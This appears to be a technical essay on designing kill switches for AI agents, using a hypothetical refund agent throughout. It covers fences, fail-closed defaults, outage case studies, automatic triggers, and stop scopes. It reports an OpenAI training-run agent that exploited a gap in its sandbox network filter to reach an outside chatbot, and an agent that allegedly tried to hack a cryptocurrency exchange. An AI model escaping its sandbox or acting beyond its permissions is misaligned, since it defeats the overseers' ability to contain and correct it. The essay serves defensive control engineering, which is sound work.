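4. The central program matches the list of messages sent against the messages that arrived. Each must have ended in exactly one way: a system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
5. The central program gives its verdict.

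Work already authorized can still take effect between the first two steps. For example, a payment will go through if it reaches the payout service after the epoch has changed but before the service has its fence. Each system uses the order of events in its own log to determine whether a payment came before or after its fence, so different companies' clocks don't have to agree.

Sent messages have to be matched with received ones because two correct reports can lead to a wrong conclusion. The agent's system reports that it has nothing left to do because it has just sent its last message. The payout service reports an empty queue because that message hasn't arrived yet. Together, the reports suggest that all work is finished while a $500 payment is still on its way. Each message has its own number because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out in a simple count.

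The verdict can be "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown" (Zhu and Wang call these Quiescent, Not-Quiescent and Indeterminate). It is "not stopped" if any piece of work is known to be alive, even if other reports are missing. If no work is known to be alive but a system hasn't answered or can't show that it has a fence, the verdict is "unknown". Waiting longer never turns "unknown" into "stopped". Many dashboards have only two colors, so their operators would have to count "unknown" as "not stopped".

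Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on a single machine. A separate process had already scheduled an action when the experiment stepped in:

| What the experiment did | What happened to the scheduled action |
|---|---|
| Canceled the task | Took effect in both cases |
| Canceled the task and raised the epoch | Took effect in the one case tested |
| Canceled the task, raised the epoch and installed a fence | Refused in both cases |

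The fence also held after a restart, and against a process that had loaded the old epoch before the change. These and the rest of the 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checking program accepted all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error. The comparison isolates the cause well, because only the fence differed between the runs that failed and those that worked. But the cases involved no real payment provider, queue or outside agent, and each of these would need its own connecting software.

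Many outside services will probably never provide a fence or a complete list of their pending work. Zhu and Wang prove that the verdict for such a service has to stay "unknown", because the service gives the same answers whether or not it is about to make one more payment.

The refund company can skip most of this procedure if all payments pass through its gateway. Every queued job, delegated task and scheduled payment carries the number of the epoch in which the agent created it. Just before paying, the gateway compares that number with the current epoch and refuses to pay if the two differ. The company still needs the full procedure for effects that bypass the gateway, such as a transfer already scheduled at the bank.

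### Reversal and compensation

The stop order doesn't reverse payments that the provider has already accepted. Zhu and Wang's verdict "stopped" means only that the old permission can't cause new effects, and undoing earlier effects requires a separate permission.

Bhadane and colleagues have engineers label each type of action in advance as reversible, compensable or irreversible. The company can directly undo a reversible action, such as changing the label on a support ticket. A compensable action, such as a refund, needs a second action to make up for it, such as asking the customer to return the money. Sending an e-mail that contains a customer's private data is irreversible once the wrong person has read it. The company can also use the labels before an incident to require stricter checks for actions it couldn't undo.

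A stop order can create cleanup work by interrupting an action halfway. Many card payments consist of an authorization, which sets the money aside, and a capture, which collects it. If the stop order takes effect between the two, the customer's money stays blocked although nobody will collect it. Khan recommends treating each phase as a separate action with its own key, but SoundGate doesn't undo the authorization when it refuses the capture. A stop order can also take effect after the worker sends a refund but before it marks the purchase as refunded. A clerk who sees the unmarked purchase the next day may refund the customer again.

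If the connection breaks after the gateway has sent a refund request to the payment provider, the missing reply doesn't prove that the refund failed. The company has to ask the provider whether it went through. Until the provider answers, the company shouldn't count the refund as stopped or send it again.

The kill switch can also interfere with repairs. Releasing blocked money or correcting a payment may use the same gateway that the stop order has just closed. If the company reopens the gateway for everyone, the agent's old refunds may go out too. Staff or a separate repair program therefore need their own permission, which the gateway accepts while refusing the agent's. The epoch makes this possible because the stop order cancels only the agent's permissions.

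An action is easiest to cancel before it takes effect. Khan describes a system called Atomix that delays actions where it can and compensates for the others. The refund company could likewise hold each refund for 10 minutes before the gateway checks the switch and pays. At 10 refunds a second, about 6,000 refunds worth $240,000 would be waiting at any time, and a stop order would block nearly all of them. If somebody noticed the wrong sentence in the refund policy within those 10 minutes, the company would lose nothing. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since a card refund usually takes days to reach them.

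## When the switch cannot be read or is itself faulty

The gateway that pays the company's refunds has to read the kill switch just before each payment. Sometimes the database that holds the switch doesn't respond. It may have crashed, the network may have failed, or somebody may have cut the connection on purpose. The gateway then has a refund to pay but can't check the switch's current value.

### Refuse, allow or use the last value

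The gateway can refuse the refund, which engineers call failing closed, or pay it, which they call failing open. For a limited time, it can also keep using the last value it read. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare calls using an older value "fail stale".

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control program that decides on every action an agent proposes. If that program crashes or doesn't answer in time, the action fails. If the network between the agent and the program breaks, a company can choose to have actions wait instead, but no action runs without an answer. Waiting works for refunds, as long as the gateway checks the switch and the epoch again before paying them.

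A strictly fail-closed agent stops working whenever the switch cannot be read. A database that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. The agent is idle for all 43 minutes, and about 26,000 refunds go out late. If the gateway fails open, the refunds go out on time, but the company has no kill switch during those minutes. Suppose the agent starts approving wrong refunds and an operator orders it to stop at the beginning of a 43-minute outage. The order has no effect until the outage ends, and the company loses about $1 million.

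If outages were unrelated to incidents, only one stop order in a thousand would fall within an outage, on average halfway through it, so the expected loss would be about $500 per stop order. By that estimate, failing open looks less harmful than 26,000 late refunds every month.

But an outage and an incident can have the same cause. A runaway agent can overload the database that also holds the switch, and an attacker who controls an agent has good reason to cut the gateway off from the switch. He and Yu's broker refuses to make changes when it can't get the current value of its counter. They explain that an attacker could otherwise isolate the broker and keep using old certificates.

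### Heartbeats and grace periods

A lease makes failing closed the normal behavior, because an agent that receives no renewal loses its permission when the lease runs out. Heartbeats, the regular messages that renew a lease, only work this way if the agent receives them rather than sends them. In *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents that run a smart home, each managing agent sends heartbeats to a central agent, which marks it as unresponsive after two missed intervals. That alone doesn't stop a managing agent that can't report but can still act. HearthNet therefore also uses leases, and the central agent rejects commands from any agent whose lease has expired.

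*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ties the credentials of sub-agents to heartbeats from the parent agent that started them. If the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents lose their access. But a faulty parent that is still running would keep their credentials valid, so at least the parent's own heartbeats should come from a program that the operator controls.

The same principle can apply to people. OpenAI's staff receive an alert when a monitoring system flags an agent's reasoning as dangerous. They then have to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes must therefore pause the activity, but in that time the refund agent would issue 18,000 refunds, worth $720,000.

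Stopping at the first missed answer is strict if most interruptions are short. The gateway can instead use the last value for a grace period. Suppose the month's 43 minutes consist of 60 interruptions of 30 seconds each and one outage of 13 minutes:

| Grace period | Idle time in the month | Extra refunds if a stop order comes during an outage, at most | Money, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 minutes | 0 | $0 |
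| 5 seconds | 38 minutes | 50 | $2,000 |
| 30 seconds | 12.5 minutes | 300 | $12,000 |
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 3,000 | $120,000 |
| No limit | 0 | 7,800 | $312,000 |

Here a 30-second grace period avoids most of the idle time. Extending it to 5 minutes avoids another four and a half minutes of idle time a month but lets through ten times as many refunds. The best length depends on the pattern of outages, so the company has to record how long its interruptions last. The grace period should start at the last successful read and apply only if that read returned "run". If it returned "stop", the gateway should keep refusing.

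He and Yu tested a grace period of this kind. Their broker's local copy of the counter expires after 5 seconds. They used a test program to simulate a break in the connection to the service that holds the counter, and in all 1,000 cases the broker refused every request once the copy had expired. This shows that the expiry works, but the test did not run on the live cloud systems where they took their timings, and a real network can fail in less orderly ways, for example by dropping only some of the messages.

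The broker's stored value expires after 5 seconds, and the broker polls every 5 seconds, so one lost poll makes it refuse requests until a later poll succeeds. With an expiry of 12 seconds, a single lost poll would make no difference, but the broker could use an old value for 7 seconds longer.

The broker, the component that checks the switch, can fail too. He and Yu crashed it 50 times. In 25 of the crashes, the broker had not yet contacted the cloud provider, and no change took place. In the other 25, it had already sent its request or was sending it. After restarting, the broker used each request's unique label to ask the provider what had happened, and it recorded all 25 outcomes correctly without repeating a change.

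### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

In June 2025 a control service at Google failed and took down many of the company's products. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

The service, called Service Control, checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota, the amount of use the customer is allowed. On May 29 Google added code for further quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part of the code never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would activate it. The new code had an emergency off-switch, which Google calls a red button, but no proper error handling and no feature flag for turning the code on gradually.

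At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. The report gives these times:

| Time after the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
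| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and regions were starting to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public report, because the outage had also taken down its status page |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The region us-central1 had fully recovered |

ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m.

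The red button worked, but it took about 15 minutes to get ready and up to another 15 to reach every region. The refund agent would pay 24,000 refunds in 40 minutes. The button also turned off only one part of the code, so engineers had to find the fault before they could use it. They found it faster than Knight Capital's staff found theirs. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, suspects that the team either trusted the gradual rollout without knowing that the new code hadn't run, or trusted the red button too much.

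When Service Control crashed, customers' requests failed, so in effect the system failed closed. Google has since promised to split the service into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still answer requests when one check breaks. That makes sense for quotas, because Google loses far less if customers exceed their limits for an hour than it does in a worldwide outage. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a kill switch for refunds, where refusing a payment only delays it but letting one through unchecked may lose money.

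### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

At Cloudflare, a kill switch set off the outage itself. Cloudflare (2025) published an account on the same day.

Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They began gradually increasing the amount of each web request that Cloudflare's firewall inspects from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch built for firewall rules that malfunction. They made this second change through a system that reaches all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

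The firewall works through a list of rules, each with an action such as "block" or "log". The test tool used a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second list of rules. Staff had used the kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but nobody had applied it to an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the rule. However, because of a bug that had been in the code for years, a later line still looked for the results of the second list. That list had not run, so the program returned an error instead of the web page.

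The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. They all used an older version of Cloudflare's software with a standard set of firewall rules. A newer version, written in a programming language that rules out this kind of error, kept working.

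The repair came 21 minutes after the alarm and took a minute to spread. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) attributes part of the 21-minute delay to the company's own security systems, which kept staff from the tools they needed in this outage and in an earlier one on November 18.

### Fast stops and gradual rollouts

Both companies released software in stages, but in each outage a small piece of data bypassed the stages and reached every server within seconds. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces that outage to a change in a database's permissions, and Cloudflare says that a faulty file then spread across its network just as quickly. A stop order has to spread just as fast, but gradual rollout is meant to prevent changes from spreading that quickly.

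After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to enable more global kill switches, as the flag vendor Unleash notes. After December it concluded that changing the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. By May 2026 it was releasing most of its configuration changes in stages, with automatic checks and reversal. It can now also apply this process to control flags like the one it used on December 5.

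An agent's kill switch can't follow that example. If the refund company sent a stop order to one worker and watched it for 5 minutes before stopping the others, the remaining 19 would pay 2,850 refunds, worth $114,000, in that time. Rolling out data in stages can also cause new faults. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether Google will one day have an outage because its regions hold inconsistent data during a staged change.

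The company can resolve most of this conflict by treating the switch's code and its value differently. The code that reads the switch and refuses refunds can go out gradually, like any other release. Only the value needs to spread at once, and it should be as simple as possible. If it contains only "run" or "stop" and the epoch, nobody can leave an optional field blank.

Testing has to cover the rest. Cloudflare's bug went unnoticed because nobody had tried the switch on that type of rule, so the company running the agent would have to try its stop order on every type of action the agent can take, including store credit and queued payments. It should also reserve the fast route for emergencies. Cloudflare's engineers could have turned off their test tool in stages, because it had no effect on customers' traffic.

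Resuming work is less urgent and can be gradual. When Google's Service Control restarted in the largest regions, all its copies read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had to limit how many could start, and has promised to make them wait for random, increasing times between attempts. The refund company could restart one worker, check its refunds, and then add the others.

A fault in an agent's stop code might also do less harm than Cloudflare's did. Cloudflare wanted web requests to continue after the kill switch removed one rule, whereas a gateway that crashes on a stop order still doesn't pay the refund. But if the harness catches the error and pays through a backup route, the crash has made the switch useless. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by a reliability engineer, still recommends kill switches, because systems always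 behave in unexpected ways eventually and operators need ways to change them while they run.

### Wrong defaults

A few characters of code can decide whether a switch fails open:

```
if read_switch() == "stop": refuse()     # anything except "stop" lets the refund through
if read_switch() != "run":  refuse()     # anything except "run" blocks it
```

The two lines do the same thing when the value is "run" or "stop". If the record is missing or empty, or an operator types "STOP" in capitals, the first line lets the refund through and the second blocks it. The second line is the right one for refunds. The program should also block the refund if the database returns an error or is slow to reply.

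It is easy to write a switch that fails open by mistake. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends failing closed, but the first code sample does the opposite. It looks up a value under the agent's name and lets the agent continue unless that value is exactly "on". If an operator misspells the name when throwing the switch, the program finds no value and the agent keeps running. The function is also called "kill_switch_enabled" but returns "true" when the agent may continue, so another programmer could easily use it the wrong way round. Hemingway wrote the code with the help of AI and presents it as an experiment, not as production software.

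Flag libraries need a default as well, because a program that has just started has no last known value. When LaunchDarkly's flag delivery service failed in July 2026, the company told customers in *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) that their programs would use the last known values or, if they had none, the defaults written in the code. A refund worker that started during such an outage would pay refunds if its programmer had written "run" as the default, even if an operator had given a stop order the day before.

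Some programs didn't recover when the service did. Their libraries had logged messages such as "giving up permanently", and the programs might receive no further changes until somebody restarted them. A worker in this state looks healthy and checks its local copy before every refund, but it won't receive a stop order. If the local copy had an expiry time, the worker would stop when the copy expired, which would make the fault visible.

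### Stop orders lost on restart

A restart can also erase every stop order and bring stopped agents back. Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, the documentation for a tool that monitors agents, warns that this happens when the stops aren't saved. Programmers have to name a file where the tool saves its stops and have the program load that file when it starts. Servers restart for many reasons, including automatic recovery from the fault that led an operator to stop the agent.

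Saving the stop in a file on the same machine only partly solves the problem, because the file may be lost if the company replaces the machine. HearthNet's rule is safer. An agent that restarts with an expired lease has no authority until it has fetched the current state and received new permission, so a lost record leaves the agent stopped.

Restoring the switch's database from a backup carries the same risk. If the backup dates from before the stop order, restoring it sets the switch back to "run" and the epoch from 8 back to 7, so the refunds that the fence had blocked become valid again. After any restore, the company should start with the switch set to "stop" and the epoch set higher than any it has used before.

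When an operator "kills" an agent in Cohorte AI's tool, the tool only discards the agent's reports about what it is doing. The recording function returns the same empty result whether or not the agent has been killed, so the agent's program can't detect the kill from that result. To stop the agent, programmers have to make the program call a separate function before each action and halt if the agent has been killed. If they forget, the agent continues to act but no longer appears in the monitoring.

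### Switches that depend on the system they stop

During Google's outage, some customers couldn't see what was happening to their systems because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and stopped working. In Cloudflare's November outage, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the dashboard because the login page uses a tool that tells people apart from bots, and that tool had failed.

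A kill switch rented from another company also depends on that company's suppliers. On October 19, 2025, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs began to lose their connection to a widely used AWS database service in Virginia, according to AWS. LaunchDarkly relied on this and other AWS services, and it reports that affected customers could not log in to change their flags for much of the next twelve hours. Shortly before noon, its engineers made a change to reduce the load. The change caused so many repeated requests that about 99% of connections from customers' servers failed worldwide, and some did not recover until after midnight. A company that used a LaunchDarkly flag as its agent's kill switch might have been unable to use it during the outage, even if the switch was programmed correctly.

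After the outage, LaunchDarkly said it was moving its recovery tools out of the affected AWS region and that future versions of its libraries would switch to polling when push fails. Cloudflare has built backup login routes for 18 important services. The refund company can look for similar dependencies by tracing what an operator needs to stop the agent, such as a password manager, a login service, a network and a database. If the agent or its cloud provider could take any of these down, the operator needs a second way to stop the agent. One option is to cancel the agent's key on the payment provider's website, if the operator can log in there without relying on the same systems.

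*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA Sentry, a design that monitors agents from a processor separate from the computer they run on. The paper reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. Such a monitor could keep working if the agent's computer crashed, but it would still need to detect the fault. The refund agent stays within its permitted area when it pays a wrong claim, so a monitor that checks only for boundary violations would miss the error.

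### Misuse of the switch

Failing closed lets an attacker stop the agents without logging in. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a control for agents in fields such as medicine, in which every agent halts if it can't reach a central checking service for 60 seconds. Sharma points out that an attacker could jam the network, or tamper with the system that finds the service's address, and keep all agents in an area halted for as long as the attack lasts. Several independent routes to the service make such an attack harder but not impossible. The design is so far only a specification and a small mathematical model, so nobody has measured how well it works in practice.

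Sharma's design also has an emergency signal that makes agents fetch new rules at once instead of waiting up to a minute. An attacker could fake the signal to keep the agents busy with constant checks, or block it to keep the old rules in force. The design therefore accepts only signed signals, and at most one every 30 seconds. This limit is risky for a stop order because an attacker could use up the allowance just before the real order arrives. The refund gateway can avoid the problem by accepting every valid stop order and limiting only resume orders.

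Insiders are harder to keep out because some of them need access. He and Yu don't assume that administrators are honest, and they mention malicious emergency overrides as a possible attack. Their broker lets authorized people approve a change when the normal checks are unavailable. Each override needs the person's digital signature, must satisfy separate emergency rules, raises an alert and leaves a permanent record. Agents can't use this route because they don't hold the keys. Sharma proposes similar safeguards but rates the remaining risk of abuse as medium, compared with low for most other threats.

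The switch should be easy to throw and hard to reset, because a false stop only delays refunds, while a false order to resume can cost $24,000 a minute.

### When failing open is defensible

Sharma argues that in safety-critical settings halting an agent is strictly preferable to letting it act on outdated rules, and gives medical monitoring and energy grids as examples where the design accepts such halts. The argument is convincing for an agent that recommends drug doses, Sharma's main example, because a doctor can still look up the dose if the agent stops. It is much weaker for an agent that monitors patients' heart rates and calls a nurse, because if that agent stops, a patient could get worse without anyone noticing.

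Robots pose the same problem, since a robot arm that stops all activity may go on pressing against a person. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots that a language model controls, therefore separates ordinary tasks from emergencies. Ordinary tasks fail closed. A few emergency actions have approval in advance and remain available when the control program can't be reached:

- stop moving
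- release dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- ask a person for help

Each of these has its own narrow conditions. The robot must never carry out the model's original command just because the program that should have checked it has crashed.

This is better than failing open altogether, and it suits software agents too. A hospital's supply agent could have advance permission to reorder essential medicines in their usual quantities for one day when its switch can't be read, while all other purchases wait. The gateway would have to keep the list and count the orders itself, because it couldn't look them up elsewhere during the outage. If the agent were faulty, the hospital would end up with at most one extra day's supply of medicines it already uses.

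## Who or what gives the stop order, and how much it stops

A kill switch does nothing until a person or an automatic rule triggers it. The refund company can lose far more money waiting for that trigger than from any delay in the switch itself.

### The parts of containment time

A fault is contained once a person or system has noticed it, decided to stop the agent and sent the stop order, and the in-flight actions have finished. Stop latency covers only the time taken by the last two steps.

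Suppose nobody notices the wrong sentence in the refund policy for 20 minutes, because nothing crashes and customers rarely complain about receiving refunds. The workers read the switch through a library that polls it every 60 seconds.

| Part | Time | Wrong refunds | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 minutes | 12,000 | $480,000 |
| Deciding | 5 minutes | 3,000 | $120,000 |
| Sending the order | Up to 1 minute | Up to 600 | Up to $24,000 |
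| Finishing in-flight refunds | Under 2 seconds | Up to 20 | Up to $800 |

The 5 minutes for deciding come from tianpan.co's engineering essay *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (2026). It estimates that even a great team rarely takes less than that to alert the engineer on duty, get a reply and change the flag.

Replacing the polling with live reads would prevent at most 600 of these 15,620 refunds, or less than 4%. Noticing the fault after 1 minute instead of 20 would prevent 11,400. The speed of the switch matters more when the fault is caught quickly. If an automatic rule caught it after 10 seconds, only 100 refunds would have gone out by then, and 60-second polling could add 600 more.

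In an incident at OpenAI, most of the delay in stopping an agent came after the alert. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on September 20, 2026, an agent in a training run found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Between the first successful question and the manual stop, the refund agent would pay about 97,000 refunds, 9,000 of them before the acknowledgment.

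### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a rule that gives the stop order when a measurement crosses a threshold. Industry has long used such rules. Feldgoise and colleagues cite safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. For AI, an essay on tianpan.co recommends that the switch fire automatically wherever software can measure the sign of failure, and notify a person afterward. According to the essay, the switch then fires in five seconds instead of five minutes, which for the refund agent means 50 refunds instead of 3,000.

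| What the rule measures | Example of a threshold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | More than 15 refunds a second | Wrong refunds at the usual speed |
| Spending | More than $500 a day in model fees | Losses that don't appear in the fees |
| Error rate | The provider rejects more than 5% of payments | Wrong refunds that the provider accepts |
| Repeated loops | The same tool call five times in a row | Loops in which the wording changes |
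| Forbidden tools | Any attempt to edit the refund policy | Harm done with permitted tools |

None of these rules would reliably catch the wrong refunds, which go out at an ordinary speed, in ordinary amounts and without software errors. The company needs to measure something that the fault changes, such as the share of claims the agent approves.

Simple rules can still catch faults that nobody is looking for. Hemingway retells an account of a research system with four agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for eleven days while every health check passed. The fault was found only when somebody noticed the $47,000 invoice. If the spending was steady, a $500 daily limit would have stopped the agents in about three hours. The story is second-hand, so it illustrates this kind of failure but doesn't show how common it is.

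### A false-alarm calculation

Automatic rules sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. For example, an agent might normally approve about 80% of refund claims. Once a minute, a rule calculates the share approved in the past minute and stops all refunds if it is above 98%.

- The rule runs 43,200 times in a 30-day month. If it fires wrongly in one check out of 10,000, the company gets about 4.3 false alarms a month.
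- If a real fault occurs once every three months and the rule catches nine out of ten, the company gets 0.3 correct alarms a month.

About 14 of every 15 alarms are therefore false, but the rule may still be worth having. If staff need 15 minutes to check each false alarm and resume, about 39,000 refunds a month go out late. When the fault is real, the rule stops the agent within 2 minutes instead of 25, which saves at least $552,000 each time, or about $166,000 a month on average. The rule saves the company money overall if a 15-minute delay costs less than about $4 per refund. The delay probably costs much less, since card refunds are slow anyway.

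The company could require two high readings in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would eliminate nearly all of them, but they often have a common cause. After a product recall, almost every claim may be justified for hours, so the second reading would be as high as the first. Waiting for the second reading would also cost another $24,000 whenever the fault was real.

With so many false alarms, staff who are only alerted to a problem may start to ignore the alerts, dismissing the fifteenth after 14 false ones. Pausing refunds automatically is safer, and the person on duty can then decide whether to resume them or stop more. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for dangerous reasoning, by contrast, the agent can continue while staff look into the alert.

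A person should decide whether to stop an agent if stopping it could hurt somebody, as with the agent that monitors patients, or if the evidence needs judgment, such as a complaint that the agent misled a customer. A person should usually also decide whether to stop all of a company's agents at once. People also need a manual button for faults that no rule anticipates, and for cases like OpenAI's in which the automatic stop fails.

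### The scope of a stop order

A stop order can cover a single customer or every agent the company runs.

| Scope | When it fits | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | A customer has found a phrase that makes the agent pay | Refunds to everyone else |
| One agent | One worker has a damaged copy of the policy | The other 19 workers |
| One tool | The refund policy is wrong for all workers | Answers about deliveries |
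| The whole fleet | Somebody has stolen a shared key, or the cause is unknown | Nothing that agents do |

A narrow stop does less damage to the business. An essay on tianpan.co gives the example of four AI features that share infrastructure but fail independently. If one failed, a single switch for all four would also turn off the three that still work, so the essay recommends a separate flag for each important operation, with its own fallback.

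But a narrow stop works only if the operator knows where the fault is. If the operator stopped only the one worker they suspected, the other 19 would go on losing $380 a second. Knight Capital's staff made their losses worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis. When the cause is unclear, the operator should stop all refunds first and then release whatever turns out to be sound.

The gateway can apply a narrow stop only if each request has labels for the customer, the worker and the tool. Programmers have to add these labels before an incident.

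### Graded states

A switch can also have more settings than "run" and "stop". Ordered from mild to strict, the settings for the refund agent might be:

| State | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Run | Everything its release permits |
| Approval required | Look things up, and pay or send only what a person approves |
| Read-only | Look things up, but not pay, send or change anything |
| Paused | Nothing, but it keeps its place and can continue later |
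| Stopped | Nothing, and its tasks and permissions end for good |

TechTarget makes a similar distinction between a quarantine, which suspends a task or a queue without crashing the agent, and a hard stop, which ends the agent's network connections and revokes its keys. The article advises against a hard stop for minor faults such as unplanned spending. "Approval required" is of little use for an agent that issues 10 refunds a second, because the queue would grow by nearly 600 a minute, but it would suit an agent that orders supplies a few times a day.

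Tallam proposes six responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll it back. Modifying or reversing an action requires software that can determine what the action does. These responses are useful for everyday supervision, but a kill switch should work even when nobody yet understands the fault.

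Several switches can apply to the same refund, and the enforcement point then has to combine them. If each state has a number, from 0 for "run" to 4 for "stopped", the gateway can simply take the highest:

```
state = max(fleet, refund_tool, worker_7, customer_4471)
```

Suppose the fleet is set to "run", the refund tool to "approval required" and worker 7 to "paused". Worker 7 can do nothing, while the other workers can pay refunds only after a person approves them. The order in which operators set the switches doesn't matter, and releasing worker 7 does not lift the restriction on the refund tool. If the company keeps all current settings in one record, the gateway needs only one live read to get them.

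Tallam applies the same principle to delegation. If a person delegates work to a planning agent, which passes part of it to another agent, the last agent has only the permissions that all three share. Revoking the planning agent's permission to issue refunds therefore revokes it for every agent below, provided the system looks up the current permissions before each action.

### Stop categories in machine safety

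Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade may spin for minutes without power, while a motor under power can brake it in seconds. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power.
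- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that no power remains that could restart the movement.

For the refund agent, killing all 20 processes at once resembles a category 0 stop. It is quick, but it can leave a customer's money blocked or a paid refund unrecorded. A category 1 stop would prevent new refunds, let each worker finish or cancel its current refund, record the result, and only then revoke the workers' keys. The "paused" state resembles category 2.

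A controlled halt is usually better for payments because it lets through at most the 20 refunds already in progress. It needs a time limit, perhaps 5 seconds, after which the company cuts off the workers regardless. If an intruder may control the workers, the company should revoke the keys at once and repair the records later, because the intruder could do more damage in those 5 seconds.

### Rules for electronic trading

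Securities markets have had binding rules for stopping automated orders since 2010, when the SEC adopted the US market access rule. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach an exchange:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is out of range, judged one by one or over a short period
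- orders that appear to be duplicates

With a narrow exception, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. The rule requires a check before each action, but not a switch that stops everything. It was already in force when Knight Capital's program ran out of control, and the SEC penalized Knight for violating it.

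The EU requires a kill switch as well. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it is connected to. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them, though this doesn't have to be done with a single button. CQG's *Emergency Controls* documents a page built for the EU rule, where staff can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm after confirming the request.

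The EU rule leaves some stops to software and others to people. Firms must limit how many times a strategy can execute automatically, and the system shuts itself off at the limit. Other irregularities must raise an alert within five seconds, and staff then decide what to do. Both the trader in charge and a risk control team that doesn't report to the trader must watch the activity. The refund company could also let a second team order a stop, because the team that runs the agent may be reluctant to interrupt its own work.

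The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, the same concern as in a category 1 stop. If a firm can't delete its own orders for technical reasons, it can ask the exchange to do it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill function. For the refund company, the payment provider could provide this backup stop.

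These rules are a good model for the mechanism but a weaker one for the triggers. Software can compare an order's price with the current market price, but a wrong $40 refund looks to it just like a correct one. A law requiring only per-action limits would not have stopped the refund agent.

### The objection that kill switches won't contain incidents

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, is subtitled "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Whether that is right depends on why an incident continues.

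Some incidents continue because of engineering faults in the switch. The workers read an old value, a second path bypasses the gateway, or the automatic stop fails, as happened at OpenAI. Companies can fix these faults with live reads, complete mediation and fences.

Other incidents continue because nobody knows about them. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do, and that people can't contain an incident they haven't detected. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) mentions a possible example. Transluce, an outside research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and OpenAI had not responded. Reading the kill switch live before each action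 would have made no difference to the eleven-day loop or to the first 20 minutes of wrong refunds.

The switch is still useful even though the objection is correct about detection, because a company that detects a fault then has to stop the agent. OpenAI needed another two and a half hours to do so. Only limits set in advance, such as a cap on total refunds per hour or a short list of tools, reduce the harm from a fault that nobody has detected yet.

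### Who may lift a stop

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the refunds without asking permission. Governments may want that power too, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use it and when. Resuming needs more care than stopping, because a suspected fault is enough reason to stop the agent, but whoever resumes it has to know that the fault is gone.

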